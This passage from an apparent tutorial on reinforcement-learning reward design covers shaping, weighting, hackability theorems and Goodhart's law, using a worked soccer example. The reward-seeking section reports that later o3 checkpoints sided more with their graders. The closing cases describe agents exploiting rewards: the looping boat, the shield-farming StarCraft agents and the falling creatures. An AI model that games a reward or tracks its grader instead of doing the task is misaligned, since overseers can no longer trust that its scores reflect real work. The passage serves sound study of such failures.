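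If γ = 1, this is just the rise in potential, and a fall costs as much as the rise earned. For an agent that goes from A to B to C and back to A, the extra rewards add up to

[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0.

Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum is zero for a loop of any length.

For the soccer robot, the potential can be 0.01 while the robot is in contact with the ball and 0 otherwise. Each touch then adds 0.01 to the reward and each loss of contact subtracts 0.01, so 300 touches in a minute add at most 0.01 in total. For the bicycle, the potential can be −0.01 times its distance from the goal in metres. The reward lost on the half of the lap that leads away from the goal then cancels the reward gained on the half that leads towards it.

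The same cancellation works for a whole episode. With discounting, the extra rewards over T steps add up to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

where s₀ is the starting state and s_T the final one. If the designer sets the potential of every final state to 0, only −Φ(s₀) is left. That depends on where the agent started and not on anything it did. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and the policy that was best before is still best.

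Ng, Harada and Russell proved that potential-based shaping leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends this theorem by describing all the changes to a reward that preserve that set. The Brown University slides add a converse: any shaping reward that is not potential-based changes the optimal policy in at least one environment.

The designer's hint still affects learning. In the simplest setting, where the agent keeps a separate value estimate for each state, the *Reinforcement Learning* survey notes that potential-based shaping is equivalent to starting those estimates at the potential Φ. Experience then corrects them. A bad potential can slow training and lead the agent to explore in the wrong places, but it doesn't change which policy is best.

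*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared this method with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot and found that it sped up learning only marginally, but that its terms were much less sensitive to the choice of weights, which made them easier to tune. Knox also warns that users often overlook the theorem's assumptions, one of which is that the learner keeps a separate estimate for each state. A large neural network does not keep separate estimates, and its training usually stops before it reaches an optimal policy.

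Some designers change the shaping reward during training, for instance by phasing it out. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) surveys such methods. In video games where points are rare, a common method rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. A typical failure is "noisy-TV behaviour", in which the agent keeps watching something random because it always looks new. The survey's guarantee for these games is again that the optimal policy stays the same, but it holds only if the designer has corrected the novelty reward to ensure this.

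Shaping does not repair a wrong outcome reward. Suppose the engineer who rewards the striker for preventing goals adds a potential that rises from 0 at the team's own goal line to 1 at the opponents'. The match starts with the ball on the centre spot, where the potential is 0.5, so with γ = 1 the shaping subtracts 0.5 from every return in the striker table. The return for attacking normally falls from −1.2 to −1.7, and the return for kicking the ball out of play falls from −0.5 to −1.0, so kicking it out is still better by 0.7. By the theorem, shaping preserves the best policy under the original reward, even if the designer would not want that policy.

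### A striker that stopped at dribbling

Intermediate rewards can also hold an agent back even when the best policy under them is a good one. In *Situational Awareness by Risk-Conscious Skills*, for example, the striker learned to dribble but hardly ever scored. It played alone against a goalkeeper, with its team 1–0 down and 150 steps left, and could choose among three skills: moving to the ball, dribbling towards the goal and shooting.

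Mankowitz, Tamar and Mannor based the rewards on sensible soccer advice. The striker got a small reward for dribbling outside the penalty area, shooting from in or near it, and moving to the ball. It lost points for dribbling inside the area or shooting from far away. It also got a positive reward when its team was winning and a negative one when the team was losing or drawing.

An ordinary learning algorithm, designed to increase the total of these rewards, soon learned to collect the rewards for dribbling and moving to the ball. The trained striker dribbled for a while, then stood on the ball and kept collecting the small reward for moving to it. It ran out of time in 47 of its 100 evaluation episodes.

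The other method used the same rewards but replaced the objective. The striker got 1 if its total reward for the episode reached a threshold of 1.0, and 0 otherwise. Because the team was losing, every step brought a negative reward for the score, which the rewards for dribbling and moving to the ball could not offset. The striker could pass the threshold only by searching further and finding the rewards for scoring. It scored 74.3 goals, compared with 1.7 for the other striker.

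It also earned far more of the engineered reward than the one that stood on the ball, so the ordinary algorithm had missed a better policy and was stuck in a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. *Situationally Aware Options* (Mankowitz, Tamar and Mannor, 2017), a later version of the paper, refers to escaping "bad local optima" rather than to a misspecified reward, which fits the numbers better. The comparison is good evidence that easy rewards can stall learning.

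A threshold also has a weakness, because the agent gains nothing by doing more after reaching it. When the match began with the striker's team 1–0 ahead, the threshold-trained striker dribbled slowly upfield until it had enough points, then stood on the ball until time ran out. It scored 1.3 goals over 100 episodes. Wasting time is reasonable for a winning team, but if the small rewards had been enough to reach the threshold at 0–1, the same method could have taught the striker to waste time while losing.

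### Choosing the weights

The obvious repair for the striker that prevents goals is to add goals scored to its reward. The engineer then has to choose a weight w:

reward = w × goals scored − goals conceded.

The reward is the original faulty one at w = 0 and goal difference at w = 1. The striker table gives the return for every weight in between.

| Way of playing | Return | w = 0.35 | w = 0.37 | w = 0.74 | w = 0.76 |
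|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanders | 0.8w − 1.8 | −1.520 | −1.504 | −1.208 | −1.192 |
| Chases the ball | 1.1w − 1.5 | −1.115 | −1.093 | −0.686 | −0.664 |
| Attacks normally | 1.6w − 1.2 | −0.640 | −0.608 | −0.016 | **0.016** |
| Tracks back | 1.2w − 0.9 | −0.480 | **−0.456** | **−0.012** | 0.012 |
| Camps in own penalty area | 0.3w − 0.6 | −0.495 | −0.489 | −0.378 | −0.372 |
| Kicks the ball out of play | 0.1w − 0.5 | **−0.465** | −0.463 | −0.426 | −0.424 |

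Kicking the ball out and tracking back earn the same reward when 0.1w − 0.5 = 1.2w − 0.9, which gives w = 0.4/1.1, or about 0.36. Tracking back and attacking earn the same when 1.2w − 0.9 = 1.6w − 1.2, which gives w = 0.75. So the striker earns the most by kicking the ball out of play when w is below about 0.36, by tracking back when w is between about 0.36 and 0.75, and by attacking normally when w is above 0.75.

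A small change in the weight can therefore switch the behaviour. When w goes from 0.35 to 0.37, the best return rises only from −0.465 to −0.456, but the striker that earns it scores 1.2 goals per match instead of 0.1, and the true reward rises from −0.4 to +0.3. An engineer who raised w from 0 to 0.3 in small steps would see no improvement and might wrongly conclude that the weight on goals didn't matter.

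No weight makes camping in the penalty area the best choice. A striker that tracked back in 18% of matches and kicked the ball out in the rest would also score 0.3 goals per match, but would concede 0.57 instead of 0.6. A weighted sum can't select a way of playing if a mixture of others does better. That does no harm here, but in another task the engineer might want a compromise that no weights will produce.

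The weight can also be too high. Suppose the striker had a seventh option, never defending, with 1.8 goals scored and 2.0 conceded. Its goal difference is −0.2, but it earns more reward than normal attacking once w exceeds 4.

With a table, a designer can find the right range with a minute of algebra. Without one, designers mostly guess at a reward, train an agent, look at what it does and adjust the reward. In Knox's survey of 24 expert practitioners, 92% had designed their latest reward function this way. Knox and colleagues also found that the reward that performs best with one learning setup can be inferior with another. An engineer who settles on w = 0.4 because a slow learning algorithm happened to produce decent play with it may find that a better algorithm produces different play.

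### Penalties and caps

A designer can penalise bad behaviour instead of rewarding good behaviour. *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (2019) collects solutions from a contest to make a simulated skeleton walk at a given speed. One team found that the original penalty for not moving was so low that its agents stood still. The team multiplied the penalty by 8 and capped it at 12, so that standing still earned −2 per step and walking at the right speed earned 10. It then added penalties for straight knees, crossed legs and feet pointing the wrong way. When it had tried positive rewards instead, the agents pursued what the team called "fake rewards".

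Penalties avoid the problem of the vibrating robot, because repeating a penalised action never earns anything. But they can give an agent a reason to end the episode early. If a striker loses 0.1 points for every minute it is out of position, a beginner that wanders for 90 minutes loses 9 points, while one that gets itself sent off in the first minute loses only 0.1. Knox points out that adding a constant to every reward is harmless only if all episodes are the same length. In the skeleton contest, adding 10 per step kept the reward for good walking positive, which gave the agent a reason to stay on its feet.

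A penalty can also be too small. Under seven of the nine driving rewards that Knox's group could test, a car that drives well and crashes halfway earns more than one that stays parked. One reward, from Min and colleagues, gives up to 1 point per step for speed and subtracts 10 for a collision, so ten steps at top speed offset the penalty for a crash.

Even a reward that puts the outcomes in the right order can tolerate too much risk. Knox's example gives 10 for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that crashes on one drive in ten averages

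0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4,

which is better than staying parked. In fact, driving is worthwhile under this reward as long as fewer than one drive in six ends in a crash. To make one crash in 10,000 drives the limit, the designer would have to subtract about 100,000 points for each.

Such large numbers can make training unstable, so designers often cap, or "clip", the rewards. Knox lists clipping as a hazard and gives the example of a reward of +1 for arriving and −1,000,000 for a collision. If the software clips every reward to between −1 and 1, the reward for a collision becomes −1, and a policy that crashes on 49% of its drives and arrives on the rest still gets a positive average reward.

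Caps are more useful on rewards that an agent could collect endlessly. If the engineer counts at most 20 touches per match at 0.01 each, the vibrating robot can earn only 0.2 from touches and has to score to earn more. But behaviour beyond any cap has no effect on the reward. The skeleton team capped its posture penalties at a total of 9, so an agent that had reached that total could hold its legs in an even worse position without any further penalty.

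The striker table shows both effects. If the engineer gives no extra credit for conceding fewer than 1.0 goals per match on average, then tracking back, camping and kicking the ball out all earn −1.0, and the striker has no reason to prefer one to another. Adding even a small weight on goals scored breaks the tie. With w = 0.2, tracking back earns 0.24 − 1.0 = −0.76, the best return in the table. Without the cap, kicking the ball out was the best choice at that weight. But to set the cap well, the engineer needs to know roughly how few goals a good team concedes. A cap limits only what the agent can earn from one measure. The designer can separately limit how hard training optimises the whole reward.

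### Averages and minimums

A designer with several measures can keep them separate at first. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the reward is a list of numbers, one for each objective (Mannion, Devlin and Mason, 2017, *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*). To choose a single policy, someone has to decide how to trade off the objectives. Two simple ways are to average the measures or to take the lowest one.

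Both require a common scale. In the next table, the attack score runs from 0 for the fewest goals scored in the striker table to 1 for the most, and the defence score runs from 0 for the most goals conceded to 1 for the fewest.

| Way of playing | Attack score | Defence score | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanders | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Chases the ball | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
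| Attacks normally | 1.00 | 0.46 | **0.73** | 0.46 |
| Tracks back | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.71 | **0.69** |
| Camps in own penalty area | 0.13 | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Kicks the ball out of play | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The average ranks normal attacking first by a small margin, and normal attacking also has the best goal difference. But averaging lets a high score on one measure make up for complete failure on another. A striker that kicks the ball out of play has an attack score of zero but still averages 0.50. This is higher than the average for the striker that chases the ball, although their goal differences are equal.

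Adding more measures can make this worse. Suppose the engineer also includes shots faced and time the ball spends in the team's own half, and both give the same scores as goals conceded. Three of the four measures now reward defence, so the engineer has in effect tripled its weight while trying to make the reward more thorough. Kicking the ball out averages 0.75, ahead of tracking back at 0.70 and attacking at 0.60. Knox lists redundant measures like these as a common mistake.

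Duplicating a measure doesn't change the minimum, and the striker that kicks the ball out scores 0. But tracking back scores highest, even though its goal difference is 0.1 worse than that of normal attacking, because the minimum rewards balance rather than the total. The minimum is also harder to learn from. A striker that chases the ball has a defence score of 0.23, and until that improves, learning to score more goals doesn't raise its reward. Because the lowest measure alone sets the reward, one faulty measure can make it useless. If the counter of goals conceded sticks at its worst value, every way of playing scores 0 and the striker learns nothing.

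## Why an agent exploits the difference between measure and task

Engineers usually trust a proxy because it has tracked the task in everything they have seen so far. The engineer in the soccer example had good evidence of this kind. Over the first three rows of the striker table (wandering, chasing the ball and attacking normally), the correlation between proxy and true reward is 0.997, where 1 would be an exact rising straight line. The correlation drops to 0.39 over all six rows and is −0.96 over the last four, where every improvement in the proxy comes with a worse goal difference.

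### Training leaves the range where the proxy worked

If the engineer fitted a straight line to the first three rows, it would predict a goal difference of +2.0 for the last row, where the striker kicks the ball out of play. The actual difference is −0.4.

The figure of 0.997 is accurate for beginners and ordinary strikers, and it would probably hold for the next hundred strikers of the same sort. But training keeps changing the policy in whatever direction raises the proxy return, so the policy soon plays in ways that nobody had seen when the engineer checked the proxy.

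A better learning algorithm can take the agent further from familiar behaviour even if the reward stays the same. Skalse and colleagues mention the Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot many researchers use as a test. One group's agent learned to cartwheel and beat earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator. A proxy that worked well with a weak algorithm may therefore fail with a strong one.

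This is a case of Goodhart's law. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) gives the popular version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Universities, for instance, have rejected their most qualified applicants to look selective and boost their ratings.

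Goodhart's law is a rule of thumb that doesn't specify which measures will fail, when, or how badly. Researchers have tried to answer those questions with mathematics.

### Almost every proxy is hackable

Skalse and colleagues ask when a proxy is safe no matter how training proceeds. In symbols, their definition of a hackable pair requires two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

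If no switch of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return, the pair is unhackable.

Both rewards rank normal attacking first, chasing the ball second and wandering last, so the first three rows of the striker table look unhackable. But a striker can also mix its ways of playing, for instance by tossing a weighted coin before each match. It might wander in 51% of matches and attack normally in 49%.

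| Way of playing | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| 51% wandering, 49% attacking normally | −1.506 | −0.314 |
| Chasing the ball | −1.500 | −0.400 |

Switching from the mixture to chasing the ball slightly improves the proxy but makes goal difference worse, so the pair is hackable even within the range where the correlation was 0.997.

This is not an accident of the numbers. The return of a policy depends on how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. If F(s, a) is that frequency (with later visits counting for less if there is a discount factor) and R(s, a) is the reward for each visit, then

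J = the sum of R(s, a) × F(s, a) over all states and actions.

An agent's total reward is like a shopping bill, with rewards as prices and visits as quantities. If shoppers can vary the quantities freely, two price lists will rank all baskets in the same order by cost only if one list is a scaled copy of the other.

The coin toss gives the simplest version of the proof. Two unhackable rewards must share a best policy and a worst policy, which here are attacking normally and wandering. Any third policy has the same true return as some mixture of those two, and the same proxy return as some possibly different mixture. Chasing the ball matches a mixture with 43% attacking on the true reward and one with 50% attacking on the proxy. Any mixture between 43% and 50% then has a higher true return than chasing the ball but a lower proxy return. The rewards are therefore unhackable only if the two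 percentages are equal for every policy, in which case the rewards rank all policies identically. If chasing the ball scored 1.2 goals per match instead of 1.1, both percentages would be 50%, and the two rewards would rank all mixtures of the three policies the same way.

A striker that tosses a coin before the match has to remember the result. Many agents have no such memory, and choose each action with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for these agents, though the proof is harder. Over the set of all such policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same return or both rank the policies the same way. Neither exception helps an engineer who wants a simpler measure. Considering only policies that come close to the best proxy return, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, doesn't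 help either, because the theorem covers any set of policies in which an agent can make small adjustments in every direction.

Safe proxies exist when the agent has only a finite number of policies to choose from. An agent that always takes the same action in the same state meets this condition if there are finitely many states and actions. For any finite set whose policies don't all produce the same visits, Skalse and colleagues prove that every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. They gradually change the true reward until it is about to reverse the order of two policies. At that point the two policies tie, so the proxy doesn't favor the worse one.

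If the reward is w × goals scored − goals conceded, tracking back and normal attacking earn the same reward when w is lowered from 1 to 0.75. At that weight, the proxy doesn't reverse the order of any two of the six rows, but here too it can reverse the order once mixtures of behaviors are included. A striker that attacks normally in 95% of matches and wanders in the rest has a goal difference of +0.33 and a proxy return of −0.06. A striker that always tracks back has a lower goal difference, +0.3, but a higher proxy return, 0.

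Even with a finite set, it isn't obvious which simplifications are safe. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards the robot only for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards it only for the attic is hackable, because the robot earns more by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms. Rounding can also make a proxy hackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy of 1 point per room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because the kitchen alone is worth more than the other two rooms together but earns the robot fewer points.

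Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers cannot rely on the narrowness of a task, such as washing dishes, to keep an agent from doing anything they would object to. A reward for washing dishes is also a proxy for everything else the designers value, and by the theorem that proxy is hackable. The conclusion is correct about what is possible, but it gives no reason to expect a dishwashing robot to do much harm.

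### When leaving something out does damage

The cleaning robot's owner could safely leave out one room but not two. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies such omissions when the things the designer wants compete for the same resources.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the world has L attributes, and the designer wants more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The proxy depends on only some of the attributes. The agent changes the world bit by bit to increase the proxy, and they assume almost nothing about how it does so.

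A striker's running is a resource of this kind. Suppose the striker can run 10 kilometres per match, divided between attack and defence. If it runs a kilometres in attack and d kilometres in defence, it adds 0.5√a goals for its team and prevents 0.5√d goals by the opponents. (These formulas are invented and separate from the striker table.) Because of the square roots, each extra kilometre achieves less than the one before.

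| Attacking (km) | Defending (km) | Goals added | Goals prevented | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 2.12 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 2.24 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 2.12 |
| 0 | 10 | 0.00 | 1.58 | 1.58 |

If the engineer rewards only goals prevented, a striker that starts with 8 kilometres of attacking will shift its running towards defence. This helps the team at first, because the third kilometre of defending prevents 0.16 goals and reduces the team's scoring by 0.09. The tenth prevents 0.08 goals but reduces scoring by 0.50. The striker doesn't stop at an even split between attack and defence, because each extra kilometre of defending still prevents some goals and so increases its reward.

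Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in their first theorem that if the agent's changes settle on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still higher, the agent could reduce it a little more and use the freed resources to raise the proxy.

This need not be a disaster, since some attributes matter little. Their second theorem gives two conditions under which the designer's losses have no limit. The first, called compactness, means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad in the designer's view. Under some technical assumptions, diminishing returns are enough to meet this condition, provided that the value added by each further unit of resource put into an attribute shrinks towards zero. The second condition is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.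 When both hold, optimising the proxy eventually drives true value below any given level, whichever attributes the proxy includes and whatever algorithm the agent uses.

The striker has diminishing returns, but its attacking runs can't fall below zero kilometres, so its total stops falling at 1.58. The total could fall without limit only if the striker sacrificed something that can keep getting worse.

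Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, and no amount can fall below zero, optimisation ends with about 7.1 of each of those and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulation, true value eventually fell below its starting level whichever two attributes the proxy included.

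In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth accepts this model but argues that compactness is the wrong condition. In one way it is too weak, because it guarantees a loss only if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Suppose the striker begins by running 2 kilometres in attack and 2 in defence, for a total of 1.41. Training on goals prevented takes it to 10 kilometres in defence and a total of 1.58, so the team ends up better off.

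Compactness is also too strong, because it rules out any measure of value with a floor. Neth takes an example in which optimising a proxy does harm, and maps true value onto a scale from 0 to 1 while keeping the ranking of states the same. The agent behaves as before and ends in the same poor state, but the scale now has a floor, so compactness fails and the second theorem no longer applies. The objection is sound, because a guarantee about real damage shouldn't disappear when someone relabels the scale.

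Neth proposes two conditions instead. Minimal Balance holds if at least one attribute omitted from the proxy is above its minimum whenever true value is at its highest. The state that is best for the proxy then can't be best overall. Actual Balance is stricter. It requires that some omitted attribute starts above its minimum, and that every possible state in which it reaches the minimum is worse than the start. Optimising the proxy then leaves the designer worse off than doing nothing. A striker that starts with 5 and 5 meets both conditions, because its total of 2.24 is higher than anything it can achieve without attacking. One that starts with 2 and 2 meets only the first.

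These conditions are easier to check in a real case, because the engineer only has to ask whether the team would be worse off if the striker stopped attacking altogether. But Neth's results, like the original theorems, describe where optimisation ends. They don't show how soon the damage begins, and an engineer who stops training early may never see any.

### Why the true reward rises before it falls

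Karwowski and colleagues explain the path in between. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are the visit frequencies F(s, a). The points for all policies form a solid with flat faces, and each corner is a policy without randomness. Because return is linear in the frequencies, each reward has a fixed direction through this solid in which its return increases. Training on the proxy moves the policy toward higher proxy return.

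In the interior, the policy can move straight in the proxy's direction. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's, the true return rises too. When the policy reaches a face and can't go further that way, it turns and follows the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy. This new direction may lower the true return. The same can happen at each further face, and the proxy rises less steeply after each turn.

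We can see the turn by plotting the striker's problem in two dimensions, with goals scored on one axis and goals conceded on the other. Mixtures of the six ways of playing fill a polygon on this plot. The proxy improves fastest towards fewer goals conceded, while goal difference improves fastest in a direction 45 degrees away, towards fewer conceded and more scored. Suppose training starts from chasing the ball, which gives 1.1 goals scored and 1.5 conceded.

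| Stage | Goals scored | Goals conceded | Goal difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.10 | 1.50 | −0.40 |
| Reaches the edge of the polygon | 1.10 | 0.86 | +0.24 |
| Slides along the edge to the corner | 0.10 | 0.50 | −0.40 |

In the first stretch, the striker's team concedes fewer goals without scoring fewer. Beyond that point, no mixture of actions can achieve both, and the striker can only reduce goals conceded further by tracking back less often and kicking the ball out of play more often. This second stretch prevents another 0.36 goals, but the team scores one goal fewer.

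Karwowski and colleagues tested how often this happens in small artificial environments, including grids, branching trees and random worlds with up to 512 states. They drew pairs of rewards at random and blended them to produce proxies at various distances from the true reward. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true return rose and then fell as optimisation increased. Training agents to give less weight to future rewards made the fall less severe.

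The 19.3% is evidence that the pattern is common but far from inevitable. It isn't an estimate of how often the pattern occurs in real projects, because engineers don't choose rewards at random and the figure includes even small falls.

Karwowski and colleagues also derive a rule for stopping before the fall. The designer first sets an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops when

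(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (size of the proxy reward),

where the distance is between the old and new visit frequencies, and the size is the length of the proxy's direction vector within the solid. When the proxy rises this slowly, at least one true reward within the angle θ would fall if training went on.

The striker's proxy has size 1, so the stopping threshold is sin θ. Each unit of distance gains 1 unit of proxy return on the first stretch but only 0.34 along the edge. With θ = 45°, the threshold is 0.71, so training stops at the edge, where the goal difference is +0.24. If the engineer is too confident in the proxy and sets θ = 15°, the threshold is 0.26, and training continues to the corner, where the goal difference is −0.4. Even the correct θ doesn't lead to normal attacking, which has a goal difference of +0.4, because normal attacking is not on the training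 path.

In the experiments, where the researchers knew the angle, the rule prevented a fall in true return every time. But it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The rule guards against every true reward within the angle, even though the true return would have kept rising for most of them. For example, if goals scored mattered only a fifth as much as goals conceded, sliding along the edge would have improved the striker's true return by 0.16, and a rule set to 45° would have given up that gain. The method also needs estimates of the visit frequencies, which can be hard to obtain and noisy in a large environment. It is most suitable where a fall would be much worse than a missed improvement.

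### How likely and how bad

Hackability is a yes-or-no property, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is "arguably too strict". One problem is that it treats both directions alike. A pair of proxy and true rewards counts as hackable if some behaviour has a low proxy return and a high true return, even if the agent would never find that behaviour in training. They note that an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. They make an exception for simple behaviour of this kind, because it can appear early in training and lead the designer to trust a proxy that later fails.

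Under the definition, either a small or a large mismatch is also enough to make the pair hackable. Switching from the coin-tossing striker to the one that chases the ball is enough, and it leaves the team worse off by 0.086 goals per match. Switching from normal attacking to kicking the ball out of play is also enough, and it leaves the team worse off by 0.8.

Skalse and colleagues suggest softening the definition by either ignoring mismatches below some size or counting how many pairs of policies the proxy puts in the wrong order. In the striker table, the proxy reverses 6 of the 15 pairs, all of them among the last four rows. In four of those pairs, the policy ranked higher by the proxy is worse by more than 0.2 goals, so the proxy still counts as a bad one, while the coin-tossing example no longer does. But counting pairs treats all policies as equally likely, when training is more likely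 to produce some than others. A useful probability would have to reflect which policies the learning algorithm tends to reach, and the theorem was designed to avoid assumptions about that.

Skalse and colleagues also stress that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and wrote that, as of 2022, designers had usually managed to avoid reward hacking in practice. Their theorem gives good reason to doubt claims that a simplified reward is safe under unlimited training, but it is a poor basis for predicting what a particular agent will do.

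*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* measures severity against two reference points, because comparing an agent with the best possible policy, as theorists often do, doesn't separate a missed opportunity from real harm. The baseline value is what the designer would get without deploying the agent, and anything below it is harmful. The orthogonal value is what the designer would get if the world followed a very simple course unrelated to anyone's preferences. In the building game *Minecraft*, the baseline value might be that of a city that a player has built and keeps improving, and the orthogonal value that of a world filled with random blocks.

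A return V is catastrophic to degree η, a number from 0 to 1, if

V ≤ η × (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) × (baseline value).

A robot that knocks over a vase falls below the baseline, but only by a tiny fraction of the distance to random blocks.

Whether the striker does harm depends on the baseline. If the team would otherwise field an ordinary striker, the baseline is +0.4, and a striker that kicks the ball out of play does harm. If the only alternative is the beginner that wanders, the baseline is −1.0, and the same striker is an improvement of 0.6 goals per match. Suppose, with another invented number, that a team whose movements had nothing to do with soccer would lose by 9.6 goals on average. The drop of 0.8 from the ordinary striker's baseline is then 8% of the drop to that team's result.

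The paper makes a related criticism of a definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which compares a policy with a single reference policy, the ordinary behaviour for which someone judged the proxy to be good. This comparison can show that a policy is worse, but it provides no scale for how much worse. The proposed scale grades an outcome but doesn't predict which proxies lead to it. The orthogonal value would also be hard to calculate outside a toy example, and the argument that it matches an intuitive idea of catastrophe in *Minecraft* is informal.

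### When training favours seeking reward itself

The striker doesn't need any notion of reward to kick the ball out of play. Training strengthens whatever behavior scored well, which can produce a habit that works only in soccer. A more general strategy is to work out what the grader will score highly in any task, and then do that. Researchers call this reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) suggests that training might produce it because tracking the grader is a reliable way to earn reward under almost any reward function.

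*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes, based on a toy model, that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

A simple calculation shows why the prediction is plausible. Suppose an agent trains for 10,000 episodes. If they all take place in one environment, a trick that works only there can earn reward in every episode. If they are split evenly over 100 environments, each local trick can earn reward in only 100 episodes, while a strategy that works everywhere, such as reward-seeking, can still earn it in all 10,000. In the toy model, even if reward-seeking is very rare at the start, enough variety in training can make it dominant by the end.

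Training on varied tasks should favour other general skills besides reward-seeking. Arithmetic, for example, is useful in many tasks, and an agent that learns it isn't seeking reward. The prediction that variety favours reward-seeking therefore depends on how common reward-seeking is at the start and how much it adds to the agent's score beyond what honest skill would earn.

The evidence from trained models is mixed. Later versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a single training run sided more with their grader than earlier ones did, but *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a failed replication on the open model Olmo 3. One failed replication on a different model doesn't refute the prediction. A direct test would have to vary the number of environments while holding the amount of computing fixed.

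## Classic cases to check a proposed reward against

In theory an agent could exploit almost any simplified reward, but the theorems don't help an engineer find the flaw in a particular one. Past failures are more useful for that because the same few mistakes recur in many of them. An engineer can check a new reward for the faults in the cases below.

### Points the agent can earn again and again

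OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that researchers trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. Most players try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets beside the route, not for progress along the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing, so they used it as the reward. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

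A boat can score more by circling than by racing. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the course has 60 targets and takes two minutes to complete. A circling boat that knocks over three targets every five seconds hits 72 in the same two minutes, 20% more, and it can continue for as long as the game lasts.

The fault is obvious only to someone who watches the boat, because a boat that outscores people by 20% looks like an excellent racer on score alone. OpenAI suggested having the agent imitate human players or letting people rate its races, and thought a very small amount of such feedback might have been enough. It also suggested training on many similar games, so that the agent could infer that the goal of a race is to finish. But an agent might infer the wrong thing, such as that driving off the road never matters much. The post doesn't test any of these remedies.

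Dharna and colleagues point out that the agent would probably not have gone in circles if the targets had been elsewhere or the course had lacked a lagoon, so a reviewer needs to look at the course layout as well as the reward.

Their collection includes a similar account from Mikayel Samvelyan, who helped build a set of practice battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. The task was to defeat an enemy team, and the reward counted the damage the agents did to enemies' health and shields. One of the game's armies has shields that grow back. The agents learned to let these shields recover and shoot them down again instead of killing the enemies. Suppose an enemy has 100 points of health and 50 of shield (these numbers are also invented). Killing it straight away earns 150, while removing its shield four times earns 200 and leaves it alive to earn more from. The researchers patched the exploit.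 One possible fix is to subtract points as a shield grows back, so that a full cycle earns nothing.

Peter Whidden wanted his agent for the adventure game *Pokémon Red* to explore, so he rewarded it whenever the screen differed enough from every screen it had stored. The agent soon left the starting room but then stayed in one part of the first town, where moving water, flowers and people walking about kept combining into screens that counted as new and earned it more reward. Raising the threshold for a new screen solved the problem, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

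Designers sometimes accept repeatable points because they have no practical alternative. In the game *NetHack*, a player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and return to the surface. Agents succeed so rarely that they learn nothing from a reward for this alone, so designers usually reward the game score, which includes points for killing monsters. In a 2021 contest, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters.

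A reviewer can check for this fault by following the agent through a loop back to where it started, as with the ball-touching robot and the circling bicycle, and adding up the reward. If the total is positive, the agent may earn more by repeating the loop than by finishing the task.

### Measures that miss part of the task

In 1994 Karl Sims tried to produce simulated creatures that could walk. He used digital evolution, which copies the highest-scoring candidates, randomly changes the copies and repeats the process. The score acts as a reward. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that each creature's score was its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved to be tall and rigid, and they moved by falling over. Some added a somersault to get further.

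Falling scores well because a tall body's centre moves sideways as it topples. When a rigid pole 10 metres tall topples about its foot, its centre moves 5 metres sideways, which averages 0.5 metres per second over the ten seconds. A pole twice as tall scores twice as much. The measure left out whether the creature could keep moving once it was on the ground. Sims fixed this by giving each creature time to fall before rewarding any movement.

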